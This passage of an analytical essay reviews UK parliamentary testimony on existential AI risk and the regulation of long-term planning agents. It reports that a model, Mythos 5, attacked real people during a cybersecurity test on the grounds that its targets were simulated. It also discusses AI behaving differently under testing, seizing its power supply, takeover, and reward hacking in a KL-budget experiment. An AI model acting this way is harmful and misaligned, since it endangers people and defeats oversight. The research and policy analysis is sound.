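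One incident doesn't fit Cohen's picture. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

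Cohen expected a clever system to behave well if it suspected a test. Mythos 5 instead treated that suspicion as an excuse for behaving badly. Testing exposed the fault, so it has some use with today's models, though none of them is the all-round superior intelligence Cohen was describing. The danger is that a developer will accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

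Two senior computer scientists had put more faith in testing when they appeared before the Committee on 22 February 2023. Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford called it "a counsel of despair" to accept that AI systems must be black boxes, and pointed to the extraordinary testing that aviation software undergoes (Q151–152). Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton said that auditors could test and simulate systems that nobody could explain. Both were answering questions about transparency, not extinction. Their advice is sound for most of the software a regulator will see, but a superhuman AI, unlike aviation software, might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

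### Making AI depend on its electricity

Katherine Fletcher, a biologist by training, approached the control problem through biology. She said at Q52 that living things keep one another in check by competing for resources, and so end up in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory puzzle, each of two players gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither does than if both do. She asked whether any AI could play it well enough to reach a "win-win", and whether regulators should make sure that an AI valued the electricity and maintenance it needs to exist.

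Cohen said that AI could already solve the dilemma in a simple enough setting, and he expected more advanced systems to find the best strategy in harder ones. On the point about resources, he agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI would start to worry about power failures, because a failure would threaten its ability to achieve its goals. Fletcher wanted regulators to tell the AI this from the beginning, "so that it knows it is beholden to a higher master". Cohen was less confident that anyone could write such a rule (Q54).

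He might have made a stronger objection to Fletcher's idea. An AI that worries about its electricity has a motive to obey whoever controls the supply, but also a motive to take control of the supply itself. Which motive it acts on depends on whether it could succeed in taking control, and that was the question Fletcher hoped to avoid. Her idea does offer some temporary protection, because a far-sighted AI has a selfish reason to keep people alive until machines can run the power stations and replace the broken parts.

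Fletcher raised the idea again in February, with executives from Google, Microsoft and BT. She imagined an AI that sets out to cure climate change and decides to get rid of cows. She said it ought to know that if it poisons the planet "it is also knackered" (Q142). That would give the AI a good reason to spare things it depends on, such as the power grid, but not the cows.

### How soon

Bell ended by asking both witnesses where AI would be in five, 10 and 20 years, and neither gave a separate forecast for each date. Cohen cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Cohen was confident that nothing he had described would happen in the next week or month, and said, "I think we have several years at least" (Q50). Bell suggested that it might take people by surprise. Cohen agreed that the world might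 look much the same only months beforehand, since technology often advances in bursts. He saw a small chance of "something like this in five years" and a chance that it would not come for another 60 (Q51).

Those dates run from January 2028 to 2083, and almost nothing that happens could contradict them. Only "several years at least" could have proved wrong by now, and it has held. As of December 2026, nearly four years later, no system is better than people at pretty much any task they can do, which was Cohen's definition of superhuman AI. The Rutherford story is a fair warning against trusting experts who call something impossible. It is weaker as a warning about speed, because Szilard had only an idea that day in 1933, and the first working reactor was built nine years later.

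Osborne's claim was more specific, so it is easier to check. Osborne said AI was "very far from human-level intelligence" (Q9) in January 2023, when ChatGPT failed the scissors-and-plaster puzzle. That was reasonable then but is badly out of date now. Besides the AISI results in chemistry and biology, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only solve problems worth about six minutes this way. The plaster puzzle was never a good test of progress either. Osborne's explanation for the failure was that the answer wasn't in the training data, and a developer could add it without making the model any better at the next odd problem.

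Osborne's firmest prediction was about work. He said AI would take over routine tasks and low-level decisions very quickly. He was confident that it would not compete with humans for at least five years (to January 2028) in work that needs a deep understanding of people, such as leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion, but he called any prediction beyond that "much murkier" (Q48).

If Osborne's prediction was right, Cohen's small chance of disaster within five years was very small indeed, because an AI could hardly outwit governments without being good at negotiation and persuasion. No MP pointed out this tension between the two answers. Osborne did warn them about forecasts in general, including those of AI experts. He said Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year for about seven years, while language models had improved much faster than experts expected (Q49).

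### Sceptics beyond the January hearing

Metcalfe had dismissed Cohen's scenario in January, but four weeks later he put a version of it to the technology firms. He said an AI might decide that "we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they were getting in its way, and asked whether the companies were thinking about this (Q135). They answered politely about general principles, outside advisers and international cooperation, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript.

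Fletcher pressed harder. Hugh Milward of Microsoft said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, came closest to a rebuttal. She argued that people set an AI's objective, choose its data, and build, test and monitor it, so she did not share the concern that it could get out of control (Q141). But Cohen also assumed that people would choose the objective. He thought the danger came from how the agent learns to meet it. When Bell then asked Hall and Shadbolt whether big technology companies took the risks seriously enough, Hall talked mainly about Britain's need for its own large language models, and Shadbolt said the executives were "alert to the issues".

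Orlowski, a newspaper columnist and not an AI researcher, was responding to the Committee's hearings. He was criticising Fletcher, and cited Cohen and Osborne in support of the sceptical side. He wrote that Cohen could think of no case "where AI has been deployed to replace people". The quoted words were Metcalfe's, from the question to which Cohen had answered "No, I cannot" (Q17). Orlowski left out Cohen's explanation that AI could not yet do what people do, and that he did not expect "gradual encroachment" (Q19). The lack of replaced workers in 2023 was therefore what Cohen would have expected. Orlowski also did not mention that both witnesses had warned of extinction. His assurance that "the machine follows our instructions" looks much weaker since the July attack.

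Other critics wrote about the general idea rather than this testimony. In 2023, Heaven asked AI experts why extinction had suddenly become a mainstream topic. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, likened the warnings to ghost stories in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted. Her comparison may explain how a belief spreads, but true beliefs can spread the same way.

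Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, who wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, are harder to dismiss because all three work on AI or related subjects, two at Canadian universities and one at Google. They worry that talk of extinction in the distant future may stop people from dealing with the harm AI does today. That is a reasonable complaint about the newspapers, which mostly ignored what Osborne said about bias and jobs, but it applies less well to the MPs, who had asked 27 questions about such matters before extinction came up.

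Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He argues that tobacco companies once defended themselves by sowing doubt about the science, whereas AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. The Committee's early hearings don't fit this account well, whatever the industry did later. A doctoral student and a professor raised extinction, and they wanted the law to forbid certain kinds of AI. Osborne had co-founded an AI company, but the executives from Google and Microsoft, who had the chance to talk up the danger, told the MPs how excited they were.

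## Which AI the witnesses wanted restricted, and what Parliament did

At Q30 in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, Crouch asked how anyone could regulate AI when experts can't agree on what it is. Cohen replied that AI was "the wrong concept", because only one class of algorithms worried him and a law could describe that class more clearly. He defined the class as "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

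That phrase excludes much of today's software. A satnav plans, but it uses a map that people gave it. A weather forecasting system learns how the world behaves but doesn't choose actions, and an agent that maximises only the next hour's reward makes no long-term plans.

Crouch also asked how regulators could deal with black box models. Cohen proposed judging the algorithm that produces the model and ignoring the resulting "inscrutable circuits" (Q32). Nobody can read a system's aims from billions of trained numbers, but people wrote the training program, so an inspector could check whether it rewards results months ahead.

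### From a remark to a proposal

Fourteen months later, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) turned this into a firm proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They wanted the law to ban developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen had not given the MPs a capability threshold. The threshold matters because a long-term planner with weak capabilities is not dangerous.

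Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, asked Cohen how the ban would work. Cohen said legislators should write the definition into law and add measurable stand-ins for capability. He accepted that the rule would catch some harmless systems, and said some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". But since nobody knows how to make one reliably, he would ban everything above the threshold and relax the ban as the science improved.

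The stand-ins are a weak point. The obvious one is the amount of computing used in training, but a fixed limit would let through increasingly capable systems as developers learned to get more from the same amount of computing. The definition also covers algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that serve a long-term goal. A developer who rewarded a model only for short tasks, then found that it had learned to prefer such plans, could truthfully say that nobody had designed it to.

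*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites Cohen's proposed ban and recommends regulating by autonomy instead. An inspector could check fairly easily how long a system runs without a person's approval. But autonomy is partly a setting that the owner can change after the system is built, whereas Cohen wanted the law to apply before then.

### Why imitation seemed safe

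Cohen told Crouch that AI mainly does two things, prediction and planning, and that he did not expect a system that only predicts to try to take over (Q29). Suppose a company wants software to write to its customers. An imitation learner, which only predicts, estimates what a good employee would write and writes that. A planner searches for the letter that would bring in the most money over the next year, which might be one that no employee would send.

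He therefore considered imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict and copy what a person would do, to be among the safe kinds of AI. He said an imitator would be no more likely to take over the world than the person it copies. (The transcript has him describing a human trained to imitate AI, but he clearly meant the reverse.) He also thought imitation could be extremely valuable, saying at Q15 that really good imitations of people could do much of their work far more cheaply and that the economy might grow "unfathomably".

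The argument is sound for one imitator working at human speed, but less reassuring for a million of them, since no human has ever had a million tireless copies. Osborne had listed copying as an advantage of AI, which can run as many instances as there are computers available (Q20). Cohen didn't think numbers were a problem. He told Kraus that imitators supervising other imitators would amount to an organisation of humans, "which is great".

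Kraus objected that predicting human writing perfectly might take more than human intelligence. Cohen agreed, but said the extra intelligence would be wasted, because a perfect imitator would produce work no better than a person's. He also thought it plausible that someone could retrain such a system towards another goal that would use the extra intelligence.

Developers of language models do something close to this. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score well. In 2024, Cohen called the result "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid", technically a reinforcement learner but not a strong one, since most of its ability came from imitation. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for tasks that software can score. Lawmakers using Cohen's distinction would have to decide how much of this training turns an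 imitator into a planner.

### Keeping the hybrid close to its human model

As a safeguard, developers penalise the model for behaving differently from the imitator it started as. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, this is the sum, over the possible actions a, of π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the retrained model takes the action and β(a) is the probability that the original imitator does. If the imitator would take an action once in 1,000 times and the retrained model always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator would never take it, the divergence is infinite, so any limit on the divergence rules the action out.

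Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this safeguard can fail because the imitator only approximates a person. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because of uncertainty about what the person would do. A retrained model with the same probabilities as the imitator is at a distance of zero from it, but infinitely far from the person, even though the person is only about 0.01 from the imitator.

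More data doesn't help much. An open-minded imitator must allow for the hypothesis that people behave as they always have until some new event happens, and then do whatever brings the most reward. No past data contradicts this, because the event has never happened. (The agent with the box and the camera likewise had two explanations that fitted every reward it had received.) The simpler the event and the behaviour are to describe, the more probability the imitator must give the hypothesis, and the smaller the retrained model's penalty for acting on it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. Extra data helps only by extraordinarily slowly using up the simple events that have never happened before.

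They also tried it on a language model, Mixtral. The model played a teacher and received reward when a student, played by an unmodified copy, replied in a positive tone. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. A budget of 10 is enough for the model to always do something that the original does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the full reward, and silence left room for many more replies. Starting to stay silent used most of the KL budget, and continuing used little. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations and rated the original teacher above the budget-20 version 88.7% of the time.

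The teacher in the experiment only fell silent, which is not a catastrophe, and the experiment tested only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theory depends on the pursuit of reward itself being simple, which the experimenters acknowledge they did not show. The proof also concerns an idealised learner that nobody could build. The result is still a problem for the argument that language models should be exempt from regulation because they began as imitators.

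The proposed remedy is an AI that imitates a person and queries a human for help, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries a human about what to do. It does so less often as it learns. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate this design, and it would limit how far a system could outperform people.

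Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, tried to make a planner safe instead. Their agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a huge loss is possible. Suppose it expects 0.8 from carrying on as usual, and a new scheme offers 1 with a 0.1% risk of −1,000. The scheme's expected reward is 0.999 − 1, or −0.001, so the agent rejects it. If even its best plan looks bad enough, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor, and that it is never the first to do anything that a short program could recognise. The guarantee does not cover a catastrophe that only a long program could recognise. Again, no computer could run the design exactly, but it is a step towards the safe long-term planner that Cohen wanted to see before relaxing his ban.

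### Osborne's approach

Clark summed up Osborne's case-by-case advice (Q1–3) as governance "based on applications, rather than a universal conception of AI". At Q37 Osborne said that deciding which uses to allow is a normative question. He separated it from technical questions about doing the permitted things well, such as whether a system is explainable, can withstand attacks or has performance guarantees.

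Osborne endorsed Cohen's evidence, but their approaches target different systems. A crude statistical formula that helps decide who gets parole would worry Osborne but not Cohen. Cohen would worry about a very capable planner running a firm's warehouses, which a regulator focused on applications might consider low-risk.

Cohen's and Osborne's rules can work together if Cohen's governs what developers may build and Osborne's governs what people may do with the systems that are allowed. The normative category could even include Cohen's ban if its question changed from "should anyone use this?" to "should anyone make this?" But a government that regulated only applications would have no power over an agent that was dangerous before anyone used it.

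### The button on Mars

Bell doubted that regulation could work, because it would have to be global and nobody would be obliged to obey it (Q44). Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone. If all countries understood what the button did, Cohen said, there would be no space race to reach it.

Osborne was more worried about the race. He called regulation the key factor in how AI develops, and wanted governments to follow the precautionary principle and "play for as much time as we can" (Q46). Clark asked whether "arms race" was just a metaphor. Osborne said it was literal, because AI can control drones and interpret satellite images, and the first state to master a technique might gain an enormous advantage (Q47). He said firms had a similar incentive to be first with an AI that could eliminate the competition, and feared that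 it might eliminate more than the competition.

Some invented figures show what Cohen's button leaves out. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, extinction costs it 10,000, and leaving the button alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the button kills everyone, pressing pays when

100(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which means when p is below about 1%. A state that puts the chance at 0.1% values pressing at 89.9 and goes ahead. One that puts it at 5% values pressing at −405 and stays at home. They want the same things and differ only in their estimates.

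Now suppose the cautious state values being dominated at −100 and is sure that its rival will press if it doesn't. Waiting no longer avoids the 5% risk of extinction, and is worth −95 − 500 = −595. Pressing is still worth −405, so the cautious state presses too. It would press even without being sure, as long as it thought the rival was more than about 68% likely to press.

Cohen's version avoids this trap because his button is certain to kill, so neither side gains by pressing it first, whatever the other does. Real governments would face disputed probabilities, so each would need to believe that the risk was high and trust that its rivals believed it too. That kind of "shared understanding" would be hard to reach, although Cohen was right that it would remove the reason to race.

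Osborne took some hope from the control of nuclear weapons, which he said the world had been "pretty good at regulating" for several decades (Q45). The comparison is of limited help because a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and much of the nuclear order depends on deterrence between the states that have them. Cohen thought the AI agent itself would be the danger, so an agreement would have to stop states from building one.

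Because Cohen's rule is so selective, it would cost the economy less than a general limit on computing, but it would also be harder to police. In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that an inspection system like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they would need to see the code to know whether it was training an imitator or a planner, and the code is what a rival would most want to hide.

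### What the Committee made of it

The interim report, published on 31 August 2023, listed twelve challenges for governing AI. The last was the "Existential challenge", and its discussion cited both witnesses (paragraphs 82–88). The Committee reported Osborne's view that the predictions could come true and that nuclear agreements offered a template, and it quoted Cohen's remarks about the button in full. It left Cohen's proposal to restrict long-term planning agents out of that discussion, so readers learned that he hoped for an agreement but not what he wanted countries to agree on.

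The Committee contrasted the pair's evidence with doubts from Joelle Pineau of Meta and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. It also cited the Government's white paper of March 2023, which had described existential risks as "high impact but low probability". Without a figure, that phrase gives little guidance, because 0.5% and 5% might both count as a low probability but lead to opposite decisions in the example of the button.

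Earlier in the report, the MPs had written that nobody should view AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions" (paragraph 16). They explained that AI is a tool, which people instruct and whose output they use. This was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the later chapter, because Cohen's concern was entirely about agents that choose their own actions, and his argument did not involve sentience.

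The MPs were also "unconvinced" that a pause in developing certain types of AI could be delivered (paragraph 122). They wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament, mainly to require existing regulators to pay due regard to the white paper's principles. Those principles dealt with the use of AI rather than the technology itself, which is much closer to Osborne's approach than to Cohen's.

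The Government replied on 16 November 2023. It agreed with the twelve challenges but did not want to rush to legislate, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*. Ministers wanted to learn more about the risks first and pointed to that month's international summit on AI safety and the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The bill the Committee had asked for did not appear.

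In the final report, which the UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024, the section on existential risk (paragraphs 205–211) no longer mentioned Osborne and Cohen. The Committee instead cited a call by Russell, Cohen's co-author in Science, for a treaty requiring developers to build in an off-switch. It found that the Government's "low probability" assessment "appears to be accurate", but gave no figure and little argument. It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and left existential risk mainly to the national security services.

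The Committee disagreed with the January 2023 evidence on two points. It told regulators to give priority to testing what black box models produce (paragraph 171). This is good advice for a medical scanner, but Cohen had said that tests would not help much against a catastrophe. The Committee was also unconvinced that a global regime for governing AI was "either realistic or desirable" (paragraph 204), although both witnesses had hoped for international rules.

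The MPs had also softened their position on legislation. They now asked the next Government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient, and to say what would trigger that decision. They suggested measures of model performance or computing power as triggers, similar to the proxy Cohen needed for his ban.

### Legislation since the 2024 election

The Labour Government elected that July promised to go further. Its reply, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published in its *1st Special Report* (2025) on 10 January 2025, accepted the need for a law specifically on AI. Ministers promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). They also planned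 to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. Rules for developers would apply at the stage that concerned Cohen, but they would depend on how powerful a model is, not on whether it can plan.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI in July 2025. The inquiry's concerns, such as privacy and discrimination, were closer to the first half of Osborne's evidence than to anything Cohen had said.

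In January 2026, when peers asked about superintelligent AI, the Government answered that the institute would look for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence" and that its findings would inform existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief. In May the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that, to ensure responsible development, the Government was building expertise in the institute, developing an industry to check AI systems, and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use". His list did not include the binding rules on developers promised sixteen months earlier, according to Westminster Brief. Regulation at the point of use can govern the parole formula, but it comes too late for an agent that is dangerous as soon as somebody switches it on.
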